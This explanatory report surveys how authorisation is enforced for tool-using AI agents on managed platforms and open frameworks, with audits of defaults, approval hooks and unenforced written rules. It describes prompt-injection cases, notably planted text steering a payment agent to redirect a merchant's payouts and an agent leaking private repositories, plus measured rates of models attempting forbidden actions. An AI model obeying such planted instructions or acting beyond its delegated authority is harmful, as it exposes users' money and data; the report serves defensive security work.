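# Will authorisation controls for AI agents spread from managed platforms to open frameworks and high-risk custom deployments?

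## What agent authorisation is and where it can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as searching mailboxes, updating customer records, running code and paying bills. Agent authorisation means deciding whether an agent may take a particular action, on whose behalf and within what limits. Older software also needs authorisation, but its programmers fixed the possible actions in advance, whereas an agent chooses its actions while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

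Cloud companies that host agents for their customers now check many actions by default. Open-source frameworks, which are free libraries for building agents, mostly leave the check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three software packages for building agents and found that none checks the details of each action by default. It is an open question whether these controls will spread to open frameworks and to the systems that organisations build themselves for work in which a wrong action could do serious harm.

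### From a request to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. The model requests an action by naming a tool and filling in its inputs, which is known as a tool call. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions as well as read data.

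Their review follows one request from start to finish. A user types "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". An orchestrator agent receives the request and hands it to a booking agent, which has a flight-search tool and a payment tool. The booking agent searches, finds a fare of 847 dollars and calls the payment tool. The user never mentioned a payment service and may not know which one the agent uses.

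The booking agent can get the authority to make that last call in two ways. The user may lend it some of their own rights, which Microsoft's *What are agent identities* calls delegated access, or the organisation that runs the agent may give it rights of its own, which Microsoft calls autonomous access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that in both cases whoever issues the authority fixes it at that point, and the model planning the work cannot see how much authority it has.

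*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes two ways an agent can borrow a user's authority. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. In impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user, so if the booking agent impersonates the user, the payment service's records show only that the user paid.

### Tokens, scopes and least privilege

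Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that requester may do what it asks. People often confuse the two, but the difference is large for agents. For example, a payment service can establish beyond doubt that a request comes from the booking agent and still have no grounds for charging the card.

Software handles much of this with tokens. A token is a digital credential that a program presents with its request, and its scope is the set of operations it permits. OAuth, the family of internet standards that lets a user give an application access to their calendar, for example, uses tokens with scopes such as "files.read" or "email.send". These scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that "email.send" does not specify a recipient, limit the content or record the task that led to the message.

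Delegation means passing some of one's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow the authority but never widen it. In the example, the user can spend whatever the card allows, but the orchestrator needs authority only for one trip under a price ceiling. The booking agent needs no more than that, and an agent that only compared fares would need no authority to pay.

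Least privilege is the wider principle that every component should hold only the authority its job requires. Parkinson and colleagues show how easily a deployment departs from it, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store and share code in repositories. An older type of access token with the broad "repo" scope lets some 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, act on every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. One of GitHub's narrower tokens would suit that task, but it might not cover the user's next requests, such as fixing a failing build, which requires writing code, or working in another repository.

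Permission for one step also does not cover the next, so an agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. Each step needs a separate authorisation decision: reading the records, sending them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent, and delivering the result to a recipient outside the company.

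### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate authority can end up using it for somebody who has none. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave this problem its name, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

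Every check in that story worked as its designers intended. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and its request did not indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer give the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer without that permission would have no reference to give.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds more authority than the person it is working for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example. An employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, and if it runs the query, the employee can read the salaries without any outside attacker being involved.

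Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. A model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Database software had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by separating instructions from data. Language models have no such separation, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the surrounding system can do. The article offers a rule of thumb that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. For example, a stranger who sends an email cannot issue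 refunds, so an agent reading that email should not be able to either.

Mellafe Zuvic tests a case where the agent has the tool an attacker needs. Planted text leads a merchant's payment agent to propose changing the account that receives the merchant's takings to one the attacker owns. If the software checks only that the tool exists and that the account number has the right format, the change goes through, because the software has left the decision about who should get the money to a model that was reading the attacker's text. Catching this requires authorising the particular use of the tool, which is a separate control from giving the agent the tool.

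Models vary considerably in how often they attempt a forbidden action when an attacker prompts them to. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, the attacker presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average and fifteen flagship models in 19%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The test set-up blocked real payments and leaks, so these figures count attempts. A better model is only a partial defence, because an attacker can retry and companies run high-volume work on the cheaper models.

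### Approving a charge of 847 dollars

By the time the booking agent calls the payment tool, the flight request has become a charge of $847 to the user's stored card, under a limit of $1,500. The table, based on the analysis by Surapani and colleagues, shows what the payment service would need in order to approve the charge properly.

| What the service needs | In the example | Do current tokens carry it? |
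|---|---|---|
| The identity of the caller | The booking agent | In part, through a workload identity (a cryptographic identity for a running program) |
| A spending limit | 1,500 dollars | In part, where a scope includes an amount |
| The task behind the charge | One flight to Tokyo next Tuesday | No |
| The chain of delegation | User to orchestrator to booking agent | No |
| Whether the authority still stands | The user has not cancelled | No standard way to withdraw it in mid-task |

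Checking that an $847 payment is below a $1,500 limit rules out very little. The check would still allow a ticket to the wrong city at the same price, or a payment to a fraudulent merchant. Unless it keeps a record of earlier payments, it would also allow a second $847 charge, even though the two total $1,694.

Setting the limit is also difficult, because the user asked for "the cheapest flight" without giving a figure. Someone or something must turn that request into a limit that a computer can apply. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the model must not do this, because planted text that corrupts the payment could corrupt the limit at the same time. The user, or the organisation that operates the agent, must then set limits in advance for tasks they have not yet seen.

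Existing standards allow tokens to carry more detail than they ordinarily do. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds structured fields that can express a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant, which plain scopes cannot. However, each service defines its own fields, and the standard provides no general method for comparing two sets of them. A payment service therefore cannot readily confirm that the booking agent's authority is narrower than the orchestrator's. The token-exchange standard (Jones) allows a token to list every party that the authority passed through, but the earlier parties are "informational only", so a service may not base its decision on them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April, proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, which the existing specifications lack.

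AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a more complete design for purchases. A user who will not be present at the checkout signs a mandate, a digital document that sets constraints on the purchase. The merchant and the payment credential provider must then check the purchase against those constraints in ordinary program code, without a language model. This would cover the spending limit and much of the task. However, the specification leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, and the flight booking depends on it.

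### Four places for the check

Some component, which security engineers call an enforcement point, has to intercept the agent's tool call and allow, change or block it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six positions for an enforcement point, three of them inside the agent's own code. The six positions fall into four groups according to who controls them.

The developer controls the framework's code, which turns the model's output into tool calls. A check there can use the conversation, the plan and the details of the proposed call, but any part of the program that calls the tool directly will bypass it. The framework runs inside the runtime, the environment that hosts the agent and controls its files, processes and network connections. A runtime can stop the booking agent from contacting an unknown address, but it cannot determine whether a permitted payment suits the user's purpose.

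Further out, a gateway between agents and tools, or the server that offers the tools, can inspect each request and its token. Whoever runs that gateway or server sets the rules. The service that owns the data or the account, in this case the payment service, is the last place to check a request. Its refusal holds whichever way the call arrived, though often the only identity it receives is that of the credential's holder. Each position has different information and can be bypassed in a different way, so an attack that one check stops can get past another. A single set of rules can serve more than one position. Mellafe Zuvic describes a check that a developer can build into the application, run as a separate program beside it or place in a central gateway, provided every call with outside effects goes through it.

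### Who runs the agent, and how much harm it can do

Which of these checks a deployment has and which it needs depend partly on who operates the agent and how much harm an error can do. The operator may be the organisation that uses the agent, or a provider that runs it in a managed runtime and controls its identity, credentials and network path. Surapani and colleagues put simple reads at the low end of potential harm, and outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments at the high end. Both kinds of operator run agents at each end of this range.

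| | An error does little harm | An error does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A provider runs the agent** | An agent on Microsoft's platform suggests sales leads from customer data | An agent on the same platform manages infrastructure deployments |
| **The organisation runs it** | A coding assistant summarises one public repository's issues with a read-only token | A merchant's payment agent, built on LangChain, can change the payout account |

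The upper row draws on uses that Microsoft lists for its agent identities. How dangerous an agent is does not depend only on whether it is managed or self-run. Its column also depends on how much authority it has. The coding assistant would belong on the right if it had the broad GitHub token. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an agent that read a malicious instruction in a public repository and then publicly exposed material from its user's private repositories. "High-risk" here covers any deployment in which a wrong action could do serious or irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for systems with particular intended purposes in fields such as employment and education.

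The choice of framework is separate from both. A framework is a library, so a developer can write an agent in LangGraph and have a cloud provider run it. The agent then runs open code under the provider's controls, and the provider's runtime may perform a check that the library omits. The hard cases are those in which neither the library nor anything outside it performs the check.

There are four views in the debate about what comes next, and some of them are compatible. The most hopeful is that shared standards will spread the controls from managed platforms to open frameworks. Sceptics expect the controls to stay with the platforms, whose providers control the identities, credentials and network paths that make enforcement easy. Others argue that the framework hardly matters, because gateways, runtimes and the services that hold the data can enforce permissions from outside it. The fourth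 view is that permission checks alone will not be enough in high-risk deployments, because an agent can do serious damage through actions that are each permitted.

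## What managed agent platforms enforce today

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google all host agents for business customers, and each provides some mix of identities, stored credentials, permission checks and logs. AWS publishes enough detail to trace a request from a user's login to the log entry. It released its agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, for production use in October 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025), the platform hosts agents built with any framework and any model.

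### A salesperson asks for Salesforce records

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a company whose sales and finance staff share one chat agent. Sales staff may see contracts and the sales pipeline, while finance staff may see invoices and payment records. A salesperson asks the agent for current sales opportunities, which the company keeps in Salesforce, an outside service for customer records.

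The salesperson has logged in, and the company's login service has issued a signed token that includes their department. AgentCore checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and department before any of the agent's code runs. If a check fails, AgentCore blocks the request.

AgentCore automatically creates a workload identity for every agent that a customer deploys on its runtime. It then gives the agent an internal token that ties this identity to the salesperson's. The token works only with AgentCore's own services, so the agent cannot use it to log in to Salesforce.

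To get a Salesforce token, the agent presents the internal token to AgentCore Identity, which keeps the company's Salesforce credentials in an encrypted store. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* says that the store releases a credential only to an agent that proves its workload identity. The service also validates every request separately, because the agent's code may be malicious or faulty. AgentCore Identity then exchanges the salesperson's identity for a Salesforce token that carries only the salesperson's access. The agent calls Salesforce with that token, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to the result.

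If an attacker plants instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent still cannot fetch Salesforce records that the salesperson could not open. But the attacker can try to misuse the records the salesperson can open, and nothing in this chain prevents that.

*Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes problems with two simpler designs. If the agent makes every call under its own identity, the records no longer show which user each call was for. If it forwards the user's original token instead, every tool that receives the token can become a confused deputy.

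The company in the example also keeps data inside AWS. The agent gets into the company's database by exchanging the salesperson's token for credentials that last 15 minutes and open only the sales department's records. It has no other way into the database, so even a compromised agent could not read the finance records. The document library has weaker protection because the agent's own code adds a department filter to each search, and a bug in that code could show a salesperson the finance documents. AWS suggests separate libraries for departments that need stricter isolation.

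### Checking the details of a call

In the Salesforce example, the agent contacts Salesforce directly. AgentCore verifies who is asking and Salesforce decides what to return, but nothing between the agent and Salesforce checks the call itself. AWS performs that check in AgentCore Gateway, which customers can connect their tools to. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how customers attach a policy engine to the gateway to check each request against their rules before it reaches a tool. Customers can write the rules in plain English, which the service converts into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language.

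One sample rule from AWS lets a user called "refund-agent" issue refunds only when the amount is below $500. A request for $620 fails regardless of the model's input or reasoning. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. But the sample rule has the same weakness as the spending limit in the flight example, because it would allow two $450 refunds to the same customer.

AWS has since extended the gateway's checks to content and stored memory. In June 2026 it added checks that, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), screen for harmful content and exposed personal or confidential information, among other things. In August it let customers restrict each user to their own part of an agent's stored memory. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) lists 12 memory operations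 that a customer can allow or deny for each caller.

The content checks are less certain than the refund rule. They return a confidence score, and the customer must choose the score at which to block a request. A low threshold blocks legitimate work and a high one lets attacks through. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends starting with a reasonable guess, such as 0.7, and recording scores for days or weeks without blocking anything. The customer can then choose a threshold based on real traffic. LOG_ONLY mode also works for ordinary rules, counting how many decisions a new rule would have changed.

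In the last step, AgentCore Identity logs each credential operation, and the policy engine sends its decisions to AWS's monitoring service. Customers must turn on logging and tracing for the gateway themselves, although AWS reduced this to a single click in March 2026.

### What AWS leaves to the customer

AgentCore issues identities automatically, but it does not check the details of each call by default. AWS's *CreateGateway*, the technical reference for setting up a gateway, lists the policy engine as an optional field. Customers must specify how the gateway will authorise incoming requests, but they can choose "NONE". AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-gateway-authorizer-enabled* flags gateways with that setting.

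The defaults become strict once a customer attaches a policy engine, which immediately starts denying anything that no rule permits. If the customer attaches it in log-only mode instead, it blocks nothing, even if every rule in it is marked as active.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the gateway. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers have been able to make an agent or tool server on AWS's runtime refuse any request that does not come from their gateway. This setting stops agents from bypassing the gateway to reach tools that AWS hosts, but an agent with a token can still call an outside service such as Salesforce directly.

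In August 2026 AWS introduced rate limits that customers can set for particular callers or tools. A limit of zero works as an emergency block. But if the rate-limiting system has a temporary fault, it lets the affected requests through, so a customer should not rely on it alone to stop a rogue agent. AWS also offers a ready-made agent program, called the harness, whose built-in tools include file access and delegation to other agents. The default set of tools can change, and AWS advises customers who need a fixed boundary to list each permitted tool.

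Since September 2026, customers have also been able to run their own code in the harness before each tool call, and that code can allow or deny the call. In the same month, AWS released a consent portal where users review the access an agent requests before it proceeds.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities, and its Agent 365 lets administrators oversee agents and the tools they use. Microsoft lists Entra Agent ID as generally available, and it released Agent 365 to commercial customers in May (Microsoft, 2026).

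Microsoft says that agents built on its own platforms, such as Copilot Studio and Foundry, can receive an identity automatically. Each identity belongs to a blueprint, a template for a class of agents. When an agent acts for a user, it sends Microsoft's login service one token obtained through the blueprint and another that represents the user. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* specifies that the login service must validate both tokens before it issues one for the service the agent is trying to access. The login service therefore identifies both the agent and the user.

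Blueprints make large numbers of agents easier to manage but somewhat weaken least privilege. According to Microsoft, permissions that an administrator grants to a blueprint go to every agent made from it, so one agent's need for wider access can widen the access of the others. But disabling a blueprint also shuts down all its agents at once.

Microsoft's logs also have a gap. Some older systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft allows an agent to have a second account in the form of a user account. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, record actions from this second account as a user's and the agent's other actions as an ordinary application's. Microsoft tells investigators to compare these logs with separate sign-in records to find out which entries came from agents.

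For tool calls, Agent 365 lets administrators activate or block whole tool servers. Microsoft also lists rate limits, checks on request contents and security scans while the agent runs. These apply to tools in Microsoft's own catalogue. Large companies often run internal tool servers as well, but the feature that sends their traffic through the Agent 365 gateway is in preview, and Microsoft says it is not meant for production use. According to WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, a partner's copy of the announcement, Microsoft also planned a June 2026 preview in which its Defender security software could block coding agents that behave maliciously.

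| Control | Status | Does it work without action by the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: identity for each hosted agent | Generally available | Yes |
| AWS: exchange of a user's token for a narrower one | Generally available since April 2026 | No |
| AWS: policy engine | Generally available since March 2026 | No, but it denies by default once attached |
| AWS: registry of agents and tools | Generally available since August 2026 | No |
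| AWS: payments by agents | Preview opened in May 2026 | No |
| Microsoft: identity for each agent | Generally available | It can, for agents built on Microsoft's platforms |
| Microsoft: control over which tool servers agents use | Generally available since May 2026 | No, administrators choose the servers |
| Microsoft: gateway for a customer's own tool servers | Preview | No |
| Microsoft: disabling agents after 90 days without activity | Preview | No |

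The AWS registry is a catalogue that can detect agents and gateways across a company's accounts. This helps administrators find agents they did not know about, but the registry does not allow or block calls. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, reports the 90-day rule for inactive agents. Administrators have to enable this rule.

Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI and now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, ties OAuth credentials to individual tools, according to Surapani and colleagues. In its guide to choosing components for an agent, Google Cloud recommends its Apigee service for managing a large number of tools, and notes that services of this kind handle authentication, rate limits and monitoring. The guide says developers of multi-agent systems must implement precise access controls for each agent. Google therefore leaves an important part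 of the work to the customer, as AWS does with its policy rules.

### How an independent review rated Amazon's controls

Surapani and colleagues rated Amazon Bedrock Agents, an older AWS service separate from AgentCore, against their own list of seven requirements. They based their ratings on the official documentation and did not audit a live deployment. The third column of the table compares AgentCore's newer features with their ratings.

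| Requirement | Rating of Bedrock Agents | What AgentCore adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each call back to the person behind it | Substantial: the trail leads to the agent's service role and stops there | Tokens can name the user as well as the agent |
| State what authority the agent has received | Partial: permissions name actions and functions, but no task | Rules can limit a call's inputs, but still name no task |
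| Narrow authority when one agent passes work to another | None | Tokens can be narrower for a particular service |
| Limit what an agent can piece together across calls | None | A budget for payments, but no equivalent for information |
| End the authority in time | Substantial: credentials expire quickly, whatever the state of the task | Little change |
| Check each call outside the model | Substantial: checks cover the action and the resource | Checks can cover the call's inputs, if the call goes through the gateway |
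| Keep records that are hard to alter | Substantial: AWS manages the logs, and is their only keeper | More events to record, with the same keeper |

The credential that an agent uses in Bedrock Agents does not identify the person behind a request. The agent runs under a service role, a set of permissions that belongs to the agent rather than to any user. When the agent calls a function, the function checks that the request comes from that role, and can also check which account and agent it came from. The function receives the same credential whether a junior clerk or the finance director typed the request, even if the application in front of the agent knows who logged in.

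Surapani and colleagues found the same omission at Google and Microsoft. However, they describe Microsoft's general identity system for cloud software, not Entra Agent ID, whose two-token exchange does include the user.

AgentCore can also pass the user's identity to the service an agent calls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a token that identifies both the user and the agent and works only for that service. In AWS's example, an employee asks an agent for a summary of her benefits. The personnel system receives a token with her identity and returns only what she could have seen by logging in herself.

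Whether this happens depends on how the customer sets up the agent. AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* documents how to issue a token to an agent that is not acting for any user, which a scheduled job would need. heeki's blog post *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity* describes another case, in which the application calls the agent using an AWS role. No user token arrives, so the application supplies the user's name in a request header. AWS restricts who may do this, but the name is only as reliable as the application that sent it.

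The credential can also omit the agent. In the Salesforce example, AWS's instructions set the "actor token", the part of the exchange that would identify the agent, to "None". Salesforce can identify the user the request is for and the registered application that sent it, but it receives no token for the agent. This is close to what the token-exchange standard calls impersonation, and AWS's list of identity features uses that word.

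AgentCore most clearly changes the check on each call. Surapani and colleagues wrote that none of the set-ups they examined could natively check a call's inputs or the steps that led to it. AgentCore's $500 refund rule does check an input. But this finer check applies only if the customer attaches a policy engine and sends the call through the gateway, whereas in Bedrock Agents every call passes through AWS's basic permission system. A carelessly configured AgentCore deployment could therefore gain very little from the finer check.

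A move from "none" to "partial" on narrowing seems fair. In Bedrock Agents, one agent calls another under the role's permissions, and the second agent's authority isn't tied to what the user delegated. AgentCore can issue a narrower token for an outbound call, but AWS describes this as a way for an agent to reach one protected service. The announcement includes no rule that each agent in a chain must hold less authority than the one before.

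The other "none" concerns information that becomes sensitive only when combined. An agent might be allowed to read a staff directory, a travel calendar and a list of office visits, and infer from them that two companies are negotiating a merger. Each read is permitted, so checking calls individually would not reveal the problem. In October 2026 AWS let customers confine each session, meaning one run of an agent, to its own data. That stops one session from reading another's files, but it does not limit what an agent can infer within a session. AgentCore's payment feature does keep a running total and checks each payment against a session budget. With a budget of $1,500, it would catch the second $847 charge in the flight example.

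Credentials still expire after a set time, even if the task ends sooner. A 15-minute credential limits how long a thief can use it, but if the user cancels the task after two minutes, the credential remains valid for another thirteen. Since October, AgentCore Gateway has let clients cancel a long-running tool call, but doing so doesn't change the agent's credentials.

### Are managed agents low-risk?

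The platforms may have made progress because they host the easy cases, in which mistakes do little harm. The customers that Amazon names give this some support. C# Corner's *Amazon Unveils Major Upgrades to Bedrock AgentCore*, which repeats Amazon's announcement, reports that the PGA TOUR uses AgentCore to produce content and that the software company Workday uses it to analyse financial plans. Someone can correct an error in a golf article. An error in a financial analysis could lead to a bad decision, but a person would probably see the analysis before acting on it. However, Amazon chose to advertise these customers, so they are weak evidence of typical use.

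The features AWS has added this year point towards higher-stakes work. The payments preview, built with Coinbase and Stripe, lets agents pay for data, tools and other agents' services without a person approving each purchase. In August AWS extended it to metered charges up to a ceiling. In November AWS connected its harness to Windows and Linux desktops, where agents can click, type and view the screen. This lets them operate business applications that have no API, which previously required a person.

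Desktops of this kind also weaken the policy check. The refund rule works because the tool call contains a field for the amount. If the agent issues the refund by typing into a form and clicking a button, the gateway receives keystrokes and clicks, with no field marked as a refund amount, so the application behind the form would have to enforce the limit.

AWS opened AgentCore to its US government cloud in May 2026, for agencies and regulated industries with stricter compliance needs. The runtime, gateway and identity service were available first, and the policy engine followed in August. For about three months, customers with some of the most sensitive work had the platform without its most fine-grained permission check, though they could still use AWS's basic permission system and any checks they built themselves.

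HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another reposted AWS article, describes a sample healthcare agent that handles patient data, with rules that restrict each user to the tools and records they are allowed to use. The example shows that AWS expects customers to build such systems, but not that hospitals are running them. Microsoft lists infrastructure deployments among the uses of its agent identities, which likewise shows that it expects such deployments, but not that customers are running them.

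This evidence does not show how often hosted agents take actions that cannot be undone. Product documentation describes what an agent can do, and a customer story describes one deployment that went well. A better measure would be a count of tool calls on each platform, sorted into those that only read data, those that can be reversed, and those that cannot, such as a payment to an outside account or an email to a stranger. Providers are well placed to produce this count because many of these calls already pass through their gateways. The evidence so far shows that not everything managed platforms host is low-risk, but it does not establish what share of the work is high-risk.

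## What open frameworks and self-run tool servers enforce today

Open frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI do not include AgentCore's login check, credential store or gateway, so the developer must supply the credentials and add the checks. Several researchers examined the frameworks' defaults in 2026. Others scanned thousands of the tool servers that agents connect to, many of them built by individual developers.

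### What the frameworks check by default

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements for systems in which agents pass work to other agents. Every agent's authority should trace back to a person's consent, and each handover should only narrow it. Credentials should work only for the program that received them, expire quickly, rotate automatically and stop working once revoked. The system should keep a tamper-evident record of every privileged action. Something other than the model should decide what is permitted, because the model may be following an attacker's instructions.

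LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 met none of the eight by default. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, which Dantuluri and Sundi ran. They replaced the model with a script so the test depended only on the framework, and LangGraph executed tool calls that were outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that executes tools and found no permission check there, but they could have missed one elsewhere in the package. Neither method measures how many developers keep the defaults.

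They also built a runtime to represent common practice, and all four attacks they tried on it succeeded. This result adds little, because they had given the runtime one broad credential and let the model decide what to allow.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do, so their list of requirements deserves a close look. Four of the eight requirements cover binding credentials to a program and expiring, rotating and revoking them. A library that only runs tool calls doesn't issue credentials, so it would fail those four however well it was written. A score of zero out of eight therefore partly reflects what kind of software a framework is.

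Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to answer a narrower question, whether anything checks the values in a requested tool call before the tool runs. The audit involved reading the public source code at fixed versions and following a call through each package. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the inputs have the right format, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but these don't reliably stop it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model.

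Stripe's toolkit matters most here because it moves money. It limits the agent to a list of actions, and the developer can restrict the Stripe key the toolkit uses. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies. The audit covered only the public code, and Stripe's servers may apply further checks.

The payout attack described earlier tested LangChain's real code against a simulated merchant. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Both audits therefore include tests of running code, and their findings match for LangGraph, the only framework both cover. The AutoGen finding comes only from Dantuluri and Sundi's inspection.

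A framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer had supplied an authorisation rule, but none of the audited packages does that. The frameworks can reasonably be defended on the grounds that none is presented as an authorisation system. The developer has to supply the rules in any design, because a library has no information about which bank accounts a merchant trusts or which employees may see salaries.

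AgentCore's policy engine is also optional, so for this check a leading managed platform has much the same default as an open framework. The managed platforms have a clearer advantage in identities and stored credentials.

### Approval hooks and their limits

Several frameworks let a developer pause an agent until a person approves an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the pause works in six of them, using small programs with no language model. Five of the six can ask for approval before a tool runs, but all five let other actions in the same step go ahead during the pause.

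Suppose an agent decides to close a customer's account and, in the same step, to email the customer that the account is closed. The developer has required approval only for the closure. The framework holds the closure until a manager decides, but the email goes out in the meantime, so the customer is told the account is closed even if the manager refuses.

Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 on other branches that were due in later steps. A developer who knows this can protect each dangerous action by putting it after its own approval, but LangGraph's documentation describes an approval request as pausing the whole workflow.

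It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In tasks Khan wrote to make the problem possible, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with other calls in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The other calls only read data. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise. An attacker could still cause it with planted text.

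The frameworks differ more in how they resume and cancel work. When a person approves an action, LangGraph restarts the paused step from its beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step can go through twice, as its documentation warns. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks save the completed work and don't repeat it. Cancellation was unreliable in all five Python frameworks because a tool running on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

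| Framework | Default check on a tool call | What the developer can add | Main limit of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and usually that its inputs have the right format | A pause for human approval | Other actions in the same step continue |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | A pause, if the tool's author writes one | Other actions in the same step continue |
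| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a list and the key permits it | A shorter list or a narrower key | Neither checks the amount or customer |
| CrewAI | No permission check found | Human review after the tool has run | The action has already happened |
| AutoGen | No permission check found | Checks written by the developer | Microsoft only maintains it now |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Neither audit covered it | A pause for human approval | Other actions in the same step continue |
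| OpenAI Agents SDK | Neither audit covered it | A pause for human approval | Other actions in the same step continue |

Microsoft Agent Framework replaced AutoGen in April 2026, so the AutoGen result applies to software that new projects have less reason to choose. The successor's approval feature is an improvement, but it covers only one part of what Dantuluri and Sundi were looking for.

These results also don't show that managed platforms pause agents more reliably, because Khan needed to run the software locally and so left out closed, hosted services. A LangGraph agent running on AgentCore would presumably still use LangGraph's pause.

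Even a pause that works depends on the person paying attention. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most either interrupted the user often or passed the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. People who get too many permission requests tend to grant more than they should, so an approval hook suits a few serious decisions a day better than hundreds of routine ones.

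### Written instructions and enforced rules

Developers also restrict agents through written instructions to the model, which can be mistaken for enforced controls. For example, a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write "never run npm publish" in a file called CLAUDE.md to stop the agent from releasing software to the public. The model usually follows such instructions, but Claude Code also has a "deny" setting that blocks the command before it runs, regardless of the model's output.

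In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in settings. A language model picked out 870 security rules and looked for a setting to match each one. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers.

About 4.4% of the rules had a matching setting on the strictest reading, which requires the setting to cover the whole rule. On looser readings, 14% to 17% did. The difference comes from rules with conditions. For example, the deny setting can enforce "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" by blocking the command, but this would also block legitimate releases. "Never commit secrets" has no match, because the built-in settings can recognise a command or a file path but cannot detect whether a file contains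 a password.

Developers can't tell from a rule's wording whether it is enforceable. Some of the rules with "never" had a matching setting and many didn't, and the same was true of rules with "must" and "do not". Claude Code doesn't show the developer which rules have a matching setting.

Teams may enforce the remaining rules in other ways, such as writing a script that Claude Code runs before each action or scanning their files for passwords before publishing them. Yan left such additions out of the count. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files it covered, and most of the projects were small and recent. Yan counted a rule as matched if a suitable setting existed, without checking whether the developer had turned it on, so the share of rules that the built-in settings were enforcing could be lower than 4.4%.

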